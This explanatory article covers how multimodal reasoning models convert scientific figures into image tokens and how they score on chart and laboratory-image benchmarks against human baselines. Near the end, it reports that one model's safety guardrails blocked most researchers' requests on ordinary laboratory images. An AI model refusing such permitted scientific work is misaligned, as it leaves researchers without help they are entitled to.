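# How multimodal reasoning models read complex scientific figures, and where they still fall short of domain experts

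## What does reading a scientific figure require of a model?

A scientific figure presents data or observations as an image, such as a line chart, a micrograph of cells, or a photograph of a gel in which proteins have separated into bands. Large multimodal models take both images and text as input and answer in text. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The strongest are now reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers test these models with figure questions, whose answers have to come from a given figure. To answer correctly, a model must receive enough of the image and then make a series of small readings, any of which can go wrong.

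### From pixels to image tokens

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so an image must also be converted into tokens. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes the usual method. The system cuts the image into tiles, often 448 by 448 pixels, and cuts each tile into small square patches. A vision encoder converts each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A small network converts these vectors to the length that the language model requires, and a merging step typically combines each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one image token. With patches 14 pixels wide, a tile gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and, after merging, 256 tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the vectors join the words of the question in the language model's input, and the model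 processes them like any other token.

Dividing an image into smaller patches keeps more detail but lengthens the input and so increases the computation, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. Google's open Gemma 3 models keep the input relatively short. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), they turn an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then average these down to 256 tokens, so each token represents a square 56 pixels wide.

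Anthropic's *Vision* guide counts one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, so a chart of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels takes 40 × 40 = 1,600 tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and process this chart at full size. Anthropic's other models accept at most 1,568, so the service shrinks the chart to 1,092 by 1,092 pixels, or 39 × 39 = 1,521 tokens. OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 tokens for the same chart. Google's *Media resolution* guide instead sets a token budget for each image, about 1,120 by default for Gemini 3 and 4 and 2,240 at the highest setting.

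Losing 28 pixels of width does a chart no harm. A many-panelled journal figure is another matter. Suppose one has twelve panels, four across and three down, and measures 3,000 by 2,400 pixels, with curves 3 pixels wide and markers 12 pixels wide. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide publishes the exact shrinking rule, and OpenAI publishes its limits for GPT-6 Astra, so one can calculate what arrives:

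| Service | Size received (pixels) | Patches | Curve width | Marker width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard limit | 1,225 × 980 | 1,540 | 1.2 pixels | 4.9 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,156 × 1,725 | 4,774 | 2.2 pixels | 8.6 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,000 × 2,400 | 7,050 | 3 pixels | 12 pixels |

At the standard limit, each panel gets about 128 tokens. Resizing also blends a curve little more than a pixel wide with the white on either side, so dark red looks pinker and two similar hues look more alike.

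In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) printed random five-character codes at ten sizes on plain grey images from 1,024 to 8,000 pixels wide and recorded the letter height at which each of seven models read half the codes. On the smallest image, 6 pixels or less was enough for every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 4.2 pixels on the smallest image and 12.0 on the largest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a setting that matches its default, needed 4.2 and 13.2. For Claude, shrinking the image accounts for most of the loss. If it were the only cause, moving from Anthropic's larger image-size limit to the smaller one should have raised the readable height 1.74 times. The measured ratios for two models were 1.73 and 1.78 on the largest image, but only about 1.55 on the next size down.

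In the same test, Claude could read letters 4 pixels tall, far smaller than a 28-pixel patch, so a single image token, unlike a pixel, evidently holds a good deal of fine detail. Token counts also don't compare well across companies. Vohra and Xu estimate that a Gemini token covers a square about 60 to 70 pixels wide on a large image. The codes in the test were black on white, about as easy to see as anything that size could be, so a pale curve crossing four others is probably harder to read.

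Mild shrinking seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, while severe shrinking reduces it a great deal. *MM-OptBench* (2026), a test in which models set up optimisation problems partly from images, reduced its images in steps. Average accuracy for three models was 16.1% at full size, 15.6% at three-fifths of the width, 11.0% at two-fifths and 2.4% at one-fifth. The twelve-panel figure, at 41% of its width, would be about where the decline begins. Shrinking also affects some properties more than others. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell to chance at judging font size once the image was a quarter of its original width, but their accuracy on text colour stayed above 97%. The colour of a thin curve would probably be harder to judge, because letters are fairly solid areas of colour.

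When a detail is lost, a model may still answer with high confidence. Vohra and Xu also asked models 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, then examined the questions each model got wrong when shown the whole photograph but right when shown enlarged pieces of it. Two Gemini models had given wrong answers with high confidence in 43% and 48% of these cases, compared with 5% and 9% for two Claude models.

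*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) names two causes of input problems besides resolution, which are artefacts from cutting the image into patches and diluted attention. Attention is the weighting by which the language part draws on some tokens more than others. When a blank margin surrounded an otherwise unchanged picture, one small Qwen model spread its weights over the blank area and did worse. It is less clear that eleven irrelevant panels would have a similar effect. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test on cell-biology figures, all five models examined did at least as well on questions with several panels as on questions with one (55.7% against 54.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol). The two groups contain different questions, so this does not prove that extra panels are harmless, but it does suggest that the number of panels is a poor guide to difficulty.

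### One question, step by step

Suppose one of the twelve panels plots the response to five treatments over time, each as a coloured curve, and the question is "Which treatment ranks second on day 14?" A reader has to:

1. find the panel that plots response over time;
2. find day 14 on the horizontal axis, perhaps between two labelled ticks;
3. read the heights of the five curves at that point;
4. put the five heights in order;
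5. match the colour of the second-highest curve to a name in the legend.

Suppose the true heights of the curves are 9.0, 6.3, 6.1, 4.0 and 2.2, on an axis that runs from 0 to 12 and is 600 pixels tall in the original file. The second and third curves are 10 pixels apart. At Claude's standard limit the gap shrinks to 4 pixels, and one patch spans about 1.4 units of the axis, so both curves most likely pass through the same patch. Reading the top curve as 8.5 would not change the answer, but the smaller error of reading 6.3 as 6.0 would put the second curve below the third and give the wrong treatment.

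The list contains nine operations if each height is counted separately. If each succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all nine would succeed only 63% of the time. That estimate is too low for a plot with well-spaced curves, where most small errors don't change the order, and too high for one like this, where a single close pair decides the answer. It still shows why models that describe a chart fluently can fail on a narrow question about it. A perception error is a wrong reading of what is on the page, such as a wrong height, colour, count or label. It differs from a mistake in sorting five correct numbers, although the final answer looks the same in both cases.

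Reasoning models use more test-time compute, the computation that goes into producing a single answer, on such a question. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* describes two forms of it. The model can write out intermediate deductions, or it can produce several candidate answers and look for a consensus. Written steps help with the fourth item on the list, since five written numbers are easy to sort. They also help with grounding, the tying of each statement to the part of the image that supports it, because the model can note "orange, 6.3" before it turns to the legend. A vote among several attempts removes random errors but not an error that recurs each time. Neither form adds visual information, because the image tokens stay the same however long the model reasons, unless it can call image tools that crop, enlarge or measure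 the picture.

### Types of question

The plot of five treatments can serve for all the types that matter here:

| Type | What the answer requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | the number of marks or objects of some kind | How many data points does the orange curve have? |
| Colour identification | the colour of an element, or the element of a given colour | Which treatment is the orange curve? |
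| Ranking | a place in an order | Which treatment ranks second on day 14? |
| Value reading | a quantity from an axis or scale | What is the response to treatment C on day 14? |
| Summary | the main content of a panel or figure | What does this panel show? |
| Scientific conclusion | an inference that also draws on knowledge of the field | Does the panel support testing C at a higher dose? |

These follow the categories that Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) used in *Advancing AI Research Assistants with Expert-Involved Learning* to compare models with doctoral-level biologists, with value reading added. We keep counting and colour separate from the rest because AI companies report limitations in both. Anthropic warns that Claude's counts may be inexact, especially for large numbers of small objects. OpenAI's listed limitations include approximate counts and trouble with graphs whose colours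 or line styles vary.

An average score across question types can hide differences in what models do well. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) divides its questions on 250 scientific figures into counting, computation, comparison and pattern analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.2 on counting, 89.2% to 76.1%, but scored lower on pattern analysis, 70.0% to 72.0%. A test made up mainly of counting questions would have exaggerated Gemini's lead, while a test of pattern analysis would have put GPT-5.2 ahead.

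The early tests were narrower. *FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) used 15 templates, such as "Is X the maximum?" and "Does X intersect Y?", to generate over a million yes-or-no questions about more than 100,000 synthetic plots. The paper's best model answered 72.4% of questions correctly when the plots paired chart types and colours in ways absent from its training, compared with 50% for guessing.

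### Scoring the answers

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, but its scores depend heavily on which wrong options are offered. *SciFIBench* (Roberts, Han and colleagues, 2024) asked models to pick the caption of a computer-science figure from five candidates. GPT-4o chose correctly 75.4% of the time when the wrong captions closely resembled the right one, and 99.6% when they were chosen at random. Shuffling the order of the options moved scores within a range of 5%.

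Requiring exact answers leaves less room for luck but doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wild guess. *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)* (Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports both the share of exact counts and the average size of the error when models count clusters and outliers in scatterplots. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the exact number of outliers on at most 58% of plots, and its average error reached 18.54 on plots that contained few outliers. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Given several worked examples, GPT-4.1 counted the clusters correctly on 95.3% of plots but placed only about 20% of cluster centres within the 10-pixel tolerance the team set for positions.

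For value reading, an accepted range is usually fairer than either extreme, since two careful people will rarely read the same decimal off an axis. In *VIALS*, a set of 161 questions on laboratory images, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) had experts set such a range where a question allowed several answers. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each response was right, using the question, the reference answer and any accepted range. Human experts marked 4,685 of the same responses and agreed with the model 99.9% of the time. Agreement that high is plausible because the reference answers are short. It should not carry over to summaries or scientific conclusions, where the judge has to weigh what a good answer would include.

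An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds at the same task. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. A model that is right 80% of the time on every question would score 51% on pass^3 and 99% on pass@3. Real models' accuracy varies more from question to question. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts for 31% of one group of tasks and on at least one for 54%. On VIALS in August 2026, the two best models averaged 26.5%, and their pass^3 was under 17%. If every attempt had an independent 26.5% chance of success on every task, pass^3 would be about 2%. A score near 17% would therefore mean that the model reads some images reliably and many more almost never correctly.

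### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score people get on the same questions. It is most reliable as a check on the test, because if people can answer a question from the figure, a model's failure can't be explained by the question being unanswerable. Whether the baseline also shows that a model reads "like an expert" depends on who took the test. SciFIBench's human baseline comes from undergraduate and postgraduate students, so outscoring them would not show that a model matches domain experts, meaning people with doctoral training or professional experience in the figure's field.

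The eight biologists whom Liu and colleagues tested on figures also varied considerably in performance, both overall and by type of question. A model can therefore look superhuman or mediocre depending on whether one compares it with the weakest of them, the average or the best. The average is uncertain because the study used only eight people, ten figures and 88 questions, and the team acknowledges the small number of participants as a limitation.

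How well a reader does also depends on time and image resolution. Experts working on VIALS averaged 16 minutes per question, including writing a justification, and a hurried reader would presumably do worse. A person with the original file can also enlarge one panel until the curves separate, while the model may have received the whole figure shrunk to two-fifths of its original width.

Lau and colleagues kept a question only if independent experts agreed with the reference answer or reached a consensus on it afterwards. This helps ensure the answers are right, but it also removes the images on which experts differ. Experts would therefore probably score higher on the remaining questions than on the images that come up in ordinary work, so comparing such a score with the models' 26.5% could overstate how far models trail scientists on ordinary images.

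## Have models overtaken people at reading charts?

On charts from published papers, the best models now score higher than the people researchers have tested. In 2024 the best model answered 47.1% of one set of demanding chart questions correctly, compared with 80.5% for people. By April 2026 a newer model answered 86.1% of them correctly, and 93.2% when it could use image tools. Whether models have overtaken careful people, let alone domain experts, is much less clear, because the testers either say little about their human participants or recruited them from the general public. Models also find specialists' working charts harder. The best score on a test of such charts rose from 45% in July 2026 to about 72% in November, but that test has no human score for comparison.

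### Scores on charts from papers

The longest record comes from CharXiv, a test that Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built because they thought existing chart tests overstated progress. Some of those tests, like FigureQA, used synthetic charts and templated questions, and others took their charts from a few websites. CharXiv uses 2,323 charts that graduate students picked from preprints in eight subjects. Each chart has four descriptive questions, about things like titles, labels and ticks, and one reasoning question, which requires comparing or combining several readings. The reasoning questions have short, definite answers and need no advanced knowledge of the field.

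Wang and colleagues resized each figure so that its longer side was 1,024 pixels. Even a square chart of that size is within Anthropic's standard limit, so the service doesn't need to shrink it. People and models also get the same pixels, which makes the comparison fair. But the scores may not carry over to a large journal figure that has been shrunk a lot before it reaches the model.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, trailed people most on reasoning questions whose answer was a number that might not appear on the chart. It got 34.5% of these right, compared with 83.4% for people. The gap was much smaller on descriptive questions, at 84.5% against 92.1%, although GPT-4o scored only 59.8% against 92.9% when counting the labelled ticks on the axes.

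Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public, gives results for the same 1,000 reasoning questions and for FigQA, the part of the LAB-Bench test of research skills that asks multiple-choice questions about figures in biology papers. Each Claude score is an average over five runs at the highest reasoning effort. The tools were an image cropper and a Python environment with common image-analysis libraries. Anthropic plots the FigQA results beside an expert score from the original LAB-Bench paper. An unofficial summary of the report's capabilities chapter, *Section 6*, gives that expert score as 77.0%.

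| | CharXiv, no tools | CharXiv, tools | FigQA, no tools | FigQA, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.1% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 85.1% | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| People | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | – |

Without tools, Mythos Preview is the only model in the table that outscores people, by 5.6 points on CharXiv and 2.7 on FigQA. With tools, Sonnet 4.6 had already passed people on CharXiv and come within 0.3 points of the experts on FigQA. Opus 4.6's CharXiv score of 61.5% probably makes the latest jump look bigger than it was, because in this round Anthropic's marking model was given each model's reasoning as well as its answer. This noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score but had a negligible effect elsewhere.

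It's debatable which column to compare with people. Someone at a screen can enlarge a chart or hold a ruler against it, so a model without similar tools is at a disadvantage. But few participants are likely to have written a program to isolate one curve's pixels and measure their height. The no-tools column is the safer basis for a claim about reading, and the lead there is fairly small.

### The people behind the human scores

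The main text of the CharXiv paper describes its human participants only as "in-house". They saw the same questions and instructions as the models, and the same automatic procedure marked their answers. The published scores for the four kinds of reasoning question correspond to 340 correct out of 440, 77 out of 99, 197 out of 232 and 191 out of 229, for a total of 805 out of 1,000. The human score therefore seems to be based on one answer per question, with no second reader to catch mistakes.

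Wang and colleagues remark that people's score of 80.5% is low for questions that need no specialist knowledge, and suggest that the automatic marking or the participants' own mistakes may be to blame. Errors in the reference answers could also have lowered the score. Mythos Preview, a newer model, agreed with the reference answers 93.2% of the time when using tools, so at most about 7% of them can be wrong, unless the model gave the same wrong answers. People missed 19.5%, so some 12 or 13 points must have another explanation.

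Carelessness and marking errors both seem likely to have lowered the human score of 80.5%. People did worse when the answer was text on the chart (77.3%) than when they had to work out a number (83.4%), which is odd if they mainly struggled to read the charts. GPT-4o marked the human answers in 2024, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the 2026 results. Anthropic had switched to Sonnet 4.6 because its previous marker sometimes failed to return a properly formatted verdict, which lowered scores. Similar errors may have affected the human score. A careful person with time to check their answers would probably score well above 80.5%, perhaps close to the best model.

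CharXiv may no longer be able to show whether models read charts better than people. In mid-2026, Surge AI, which supplies human-written data for training and testing AI models, reported that leading models scored around 90% on CharXiv and that several scored above 80% on another chart test, ChartMuseum. It thinks many of the remaining misses on such tests come from errors in the reference answers, though it gives no count. If so, even a perfect reader would lose several points, and a difference between 91% and 94% would mean very little.

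FigQA is a better candidate for an expert comparison, since Anthropic labels its human baseline as expert. But the report doesn't give the number of experts, their areas of biology or how long they had. A slightly stronger group, or the same group with another five minutes per figure, could plausibly reverse the 2.7-point lead, though the 12-point lead with tools is harder to dismiss.

Expertise in a subject also doesn't guarantee a good score on a chart test. *Testing the Test* (2024) reports interviews with experts from several fields who took Mini-VLAT, a short test of general chart reading. They said the time limit on each question and ambiguities in the questions and charts had affected their performance. A low expert score can therefore reflect the test conditions, which may not affect a model.

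### Leaked answers and answer options

A model could also beat people because its training data included the answers. This is a real possibility with CharXiv, whose charts and questions are public. Anthropic removed training images that matched those in its tests, but it found most of CharXiv's question-answer pairs in the training text.

To estimate how much this mattered, Anthropic's staff altered 100 of the questions or images by hand so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest series might become one about the second-lowest. A model that had memorised the original answers should do worse on the new versions, but Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on them.

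Rewriting a test can expose a model that has learned it too narrowly. In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on 174 questions from older chart tests. When they kept the charts but wrote new questions, the accuracy of SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%, while the leading companies' models held fairly steady. The 2026 result is therefore decent evidence that memorisation isn't the main cause of high scores, but it is less decisive about small effects. With 100 questions and accuracy near 86%, chance alone can move a score by about 7 points either way, which is more than Mythos Preview's lead over people without tools.

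Guessing can't explain much of the CharXiv result, because the test offers no answer options. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess without seeing the charts, it got 10.8% of the reasoning questions right. FigQA is multiple choice, so a model can sometimes eliminate three implausible answers without reading the figure precisely. The SciFIBench results showed that scores depend heavily on how plausible the wrong options are.

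Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, removed the options. Their successor to FigQA, called FigQA2, has 101 new questions with open answers. Contractors who held or were working towards doctorates in biology or related subjects wrote them, and both contractors and in-house experts reviewed them over several rounds. The writers had to make sure that only the figure contained the answer, so that a model couldn't find it in the paper's text. Each question comes in three versions:

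- The model receives the figure as an image.
- It receives the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the right figure.
- It receives only the question and has to find the paper as well.

Accuracy fell from the first version to the second and again to the third. Laurent and colleagues call the models' reading of a supplied figure impressive, but they see a substantial gap remaining when models must find the right paper and then read its figures. They tested models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than Mythos Preview.

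Across all of LABBench2, scores were 26% to 46% lower than on the original LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. We can't tell how much of the drop came from removing the answer options, because the new test also made models open files and search for sources. The open-answer version, FigQA2, would be a better test of whether models have overtaken biologists, but Laurent and colleagues don't report how biologists do on it, so for now it only allows comparisons between models.

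### Comparisons with the general public

Data visualisation researchers have their own tests of how well people read charts, with larger and better-described samples of people. The best known, VLAT, asks 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart. Models have improved quickly on it. *Charts-of-Thought* (2025) reports that an early evaluation by Bendeck and Stasko placed GPT-4 at the 16th percentile of people. Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, measured 67.9% for Claude and found that all four models they tested had trouble with misleading charts.

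By June 2026, models had overtaken the general public on VLAT. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) tested three models 120 times on each VLAT question. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 did better than the general public on 47 of the 53 questions, and Claude 4.5 did better on 40. VLAT dates from 2017, so leaked answers may have helped the models here too.

*SVLAT* (Do, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test designed for the general public, covers scientific visualisations, which show data with a physical or spatial structure, such as wind over a country or air flowing round a car. Everything a reader needs is in the figure and its caption, and the team excluded questions that depended on scientific knowledge. They tried out 51 questions on 485 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Two-thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree.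 On average, participants took 37 minutes and got 35.2 questions right. The team then dropped two questions that few people had answered correctly, and the human average on the remaining 49 works out at about 71%.

In July 2026, Do, Ta and Wang gave the 49 questions to six models in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Scientific Visualization Literacy*. Gemini scored highest and beat the human average, while the three open models fell below it. This is good evidence that at least one model reads such images better than a typical member of the public. The format may have slightly favored the models, because people could skip questions and did so 6.7% of the time. If they had guessed instead, they would have gotten about one more answer right each.

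The models did best on scientific illustrations and on questions about finding things or judging positions. They struggled to estimate quantities and to read images that use dense textures or traced lines to show flow. The human results for individual questions suggest that people share only the difficulty with estimating quantities. People averaged only about 50% on the five questions that asked for an amount rather than a simple comparison, but 85% on the eight questions about flow textures and traced lines, which used a wind map, a picture of nerve fibres in the brain and the electric field of a capacitor. People may therefore still be better at some kinds of image, even though Gemini's average is higher.

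None of these 485 people took the test as specialists. A meteorologist would presumably find the wind map easy, and might notice things in it that the questions don't cover. Passing the public's average is a milestone in general chart reading, but it has little bearing on whether a model can do a meteorologist's work.

### Charts that specialists read

Professional chart reading often depends on the knowledge that CharXiv and the visualisation tests leave out. An oncologist may judge a treatment by a Kaplan-Meier curve, which typically shows the share of patients still alive over time. A structural engineer reads a building's design wind speed from a contour map. Surge AI built its Chartography test from charts like these. The test also includes Sankey diagrams, in which the width of each band shows the size of a flow, and Bode plots, which show how a system responds to different frequencies.

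Professionals wrote the questions, each about a type of chart its writer reads for a living. The writer also supplied the intended answer, a walkthrough of the steps and a range of acceptable answers. Other experts then checked the chart reading, the wording and the range.

Setting a separate accepted range for each chart makes sense because some charts can be read more precisely than others. On one contour map, Surge AI explains, the answer is near 150 miles per hour and anything from 140 to 150 could count. A growth chart has a much finer grid, and one question asks for the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl to the nearest half centimetre. The reader has to follow the right curve among several nearly parallel ones. The answer is 100.5 cm, and the accepted range is 100 to 101. A 5% margin applied to every chart would have accepted anything from about 95.5 to 105.5 cm, which includes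 the heights of most girls that age.

Another question is about the minimum downstream width of a riprap apron for a 48-inch pipe carrying 73 cubic feet of water per second. Riprap is loose stone that engineers lay where a pipe discharges to keep the water from washing the ground away. The answer is 30 feet, with 29 to 31 accepted. Surge AI describes a riprap task, apparently this one, in which the flow is lower than any value plotted for that size of pipe. An engineer would know to use the lowest plotted value on the curve. Most models instead extended the curve beyond its end, and one invented an unrelated formula.

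The third example uses a wind rose, a circular chart with a spoke for each compass direction. The length of a spoke shows how often the wind blew from that direction, and coloured bands along it show the speeds. The question asks for the three directions with the longest total duration of winds above 8.5 metres per second. The longest spokes may not be the right answer, because much of their length can come from light winds. The reader has to add up the bands for faster winds on each spoke and compare the totals. The answer is south, south-south-west and west.

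At launch in July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%, and most others scored between about 10% and 40%. The Surge AI's *Chartography* leaderboard of 23 November shows how far the leading companies' models had moved:

| Company | Older model | Score | Best model in November | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.1% | Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
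| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% |

Surge AI doesn't mention image tools in its account of the test, so the models presumably worked without them. Tools could change the scores considerably, since they added 7 to 17 points to the Claude models' scores on CharXiv.

Some of the rise might come from leakage, because Surge AI published all the tasks. No one appears to have repeated Anthropic's rewriting check on Chartography. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 29.1%, slightly below the 31.4% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, which is weak evidence against a large effect. If leaked answers had been enough to raise scores, Luna's would probably have risen too, although a weaker model might have memorised less. The large gains at three companies more likely reflect better chart reading, perhaps with some help from familiarity with the tasks.

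### How models fail on Chartography

Surge AI sorted the failures it saw at launch into five kinds:

1. **Missed elements.** Thin, faint or overlapping features drop out of the reading. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed three thinner ones beside it.
2. **Right feature, wrong value.** A model follows the correct curve but reads its peak two gridlines too low, or puts a place in the neighbouring contour band.
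3. **Complex geometry.** Plots of three-dimensional surfaces produced some of the lowest scores. No model used the projected gridlines that let people read heights off such a plot.
4. **Missed conventions.** A model doesn't apply a rule that specialists take for granted, as in the riprap task.
5. **Compounding errors.** One misread value passes through an otherwise correct calculation. Several models also rounded at every step, even when the question demanded precision.

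The first three are perception errors, and the fourth is a gap in knowledge or in applying it. The fifth describes how a small misreading becomes a wrong answer, so it overlaps with the others. Surge AI doesn't say how many failures belong to each kind. It found that longer reasoning didn't reliably help, because a model often carried its first misreading through all the later steps. These errors are hard to spot because a user who checks the formula and the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

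This list describes models from July 2026, the best of which scored 45%. Newer models must have overcome many of these failures to reach 71%, but Surge AI has not published a breakdown showing which ones.

Surge AI reports no human accuracy on Chartography. It describes the models as far from dependable professional use on the basis that professionals wrote the questions and agreed on the answers. This shows that experts can work out the answers, but not how often a specialist would get them right alone and at normal working speed. The reviewers' agreement can't be used as a human score either, because they were checking answers they had already been given. Surge AI also sells expert-written data, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize what models still get wrong.

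A useful human baseline would need a different group of people for almost every type of chart. A paediatrician should do very well on growth curves but might not know how to handle a riprap curve that stops short. The same paediatrician could easily average below 71% on the whole test, while a team of specialists who each answered only the questions from their own field would probably score far higher. A model that matched the paediatrician's average would be an impressive generalist, but an engineer sizing a riprap apron needs to know how it compares with another engineer.

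## How well do models read laboratory images?

Models read laboratory images less accurately than published charts. GPT-5.6 Sol led the chart test Chartography with 45% in July 2026. A month later, the top models on VIALS, the laboratory-image test by Lau and colleagues, tied at 26.5% without image tools. Newer models probably do better, since OpenAI's best score on another laboratory test rose by 23 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. How far models trail scientists is hard to judge because neither VIALS nor SPUR, a much larger test built from multi-panel figures, reports how often experts answer correctly.

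### Noise and unwritten conventions

Published charts usually show selected data with clean, labelled lines, whereas a laboratory image comes straight from an experiment that may have gone wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations as part of everyday laboratory work, and warns that tests based on figures chosen for papers may leave these out.

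A reader also has to know rules that aren't written on the image. On a gel, each sample has its own lane, smaller molecules travel further, and a darker band usually means more material. A Western blot uses antibodies to make one chosen protein visible. Biologists compare that protein's bands across lanes, but first they check that every lane received about the same amount of sample, using a loading control, a protein such as GAPDH whose level should stay constant. Comparing the bands of two different proteins is a mistake, because darkness also depends on the antibody and the exposure.

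A flow cytometer measures the fluorescence of cells one at a time, and each cell becomes a dot on a plot. Scientists then draw boundaries, called gates, around the clusters they want to study. In one VIALS question, the model must find the best boundary between two clusters of living cells and is told that the sample still contains dead and dying ones. Claude Opus 5 put the boundary at 100,000 on the horizontal axis, which separates debris from living cells. The correct answer is 1,000,000.

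Counting also needs rules. Two touching colonies on a plate may look like one, and a microscope image usually cuts off some cells at its edge, so someone has to decide whether to count those cells.

Before VIALS, MicroVQA (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) tested models with about 1,000 questions on microscope images. Lau and colleagues cite it as evidence that visual perception is a source of failure. VIALS extends this testing to seven main types of image.

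### Scores by type of image

Thirty-one contributors built the 161 VIALS tasks. Among the contributors, 87% had doctoral-level training and 74% had worked as researchers in the life sciences industry for more than six years. For each task, a contributor supplied one or more images, a question from their own area of work and a short answer. A second expert, and often a third, then attempted the task without seeing that answer, and another reviewer checked that the question was realistic and answerable.

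Some of the images are unpublished experimental data, some come from open-access papers, and others, including some of the blots, were generated with scientific software. In a blind survey, experts thought 63% of the VIALS images looked like professional work, compared with 22% of the biology and chemistry images in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert-level academic questions.

Each model attempted every task three times. The table gives average accuracy without image tools for the three highest-scoring models, and the best result among all ten:

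| Type of image | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Best of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees | 23 | 43.5% | 29.0% | 31.9% | 43.5% |
| Plasmid maps | 21 | 22.2% | 23.8% | 25.4% | 38.1% |
| Flow cytometry | 23 | 29.0% | 31.9% | 27.5% | 33.3% |
| Protein structures | 21 | 15.9% | 23.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Small molecules | 20 | 31.7% | 30.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
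| Gels and blots | 23 | 30.4% | 29.0% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Cell counting and quantification | 23 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% |
| Other | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| **All** | **161** | **26.5%** | **26.5%** | **24.4%** | **26.5%** |

A plasmid map is a diagram of a ring of DNA with its genes and cutting sites marked. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the best scores on plasmid maps and protein structures but scored only 2.9% on cell counting. A user who always picked the best model for each type of image would still have gotten only 32% of the answers right.

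With 20 to 23 tasks per type, chance could easily produce a 10-point gap between two models. The published error bars don't capture this, because they only cover repeated attempts at the same tasks. The weakness in cell counting looks more reliable, since nine of the ten models scored lower on counting than on the whole test. Strict marking probably contributes to the low scores, because a count that was off by one was marked wrong unless the experts had set an accepted range.

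Noise seems to explain less than one might expect. Blots, flow cytometry plots and cell images come from instruments, or imitate images that do, whereas software draws trees, plasmid maps and molecular structures with clean lines. If noise were the main obstacle, models should do much better on the drawn images. In fact the three leading models do about equally well on both:

| | Blots, flow cytometry and cell images | Trees, maps and molecular structures |
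|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.1% | 23.9% |

The questions in the two groups differ, and the contributors may have asked harder ones about the cleaner images. Even so, poor image quality can't explain why a model gets three-quarters of its answers wrong on clean diagrams.

Lau and colleagues couldn't evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safety guardrails blocked most of their requests. For a laboratory choosing a model, blocked requests might matter more than a few points of accuracy.

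### Tasks that models always or never solve

The best models seem to solve some VIALS tasks reliably and others almost never. Their pass^3 was just under 17%, and no model solved more than about 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. A model with a 26.5% chance of solving each task would solve about 60% of them at least once.

A model at both of those limits would solve about 27 tasks every time, 37 some of the time and 97 never. Asking again or taking a vote among several answers can help only with the 37. The seven miscellaneous tasks show the same pattern. The seven best models all scored 14.3% on them, which is what a model would get by solving one task every time and the other six never.

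Two models with the same average accuracy can also differ in reliability. Judging by the failure percentages that Lau and colleagues published, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have given at least one wrong answer on 141 tasks and been right every time on about 20. Gemini 3.7 Flash seems to have given at least one wrong answer on 133 tasks and been right every time on 27 or 28. If these inferred counts are correct, Gemini was more consistent, although the two models tied on accuracy.

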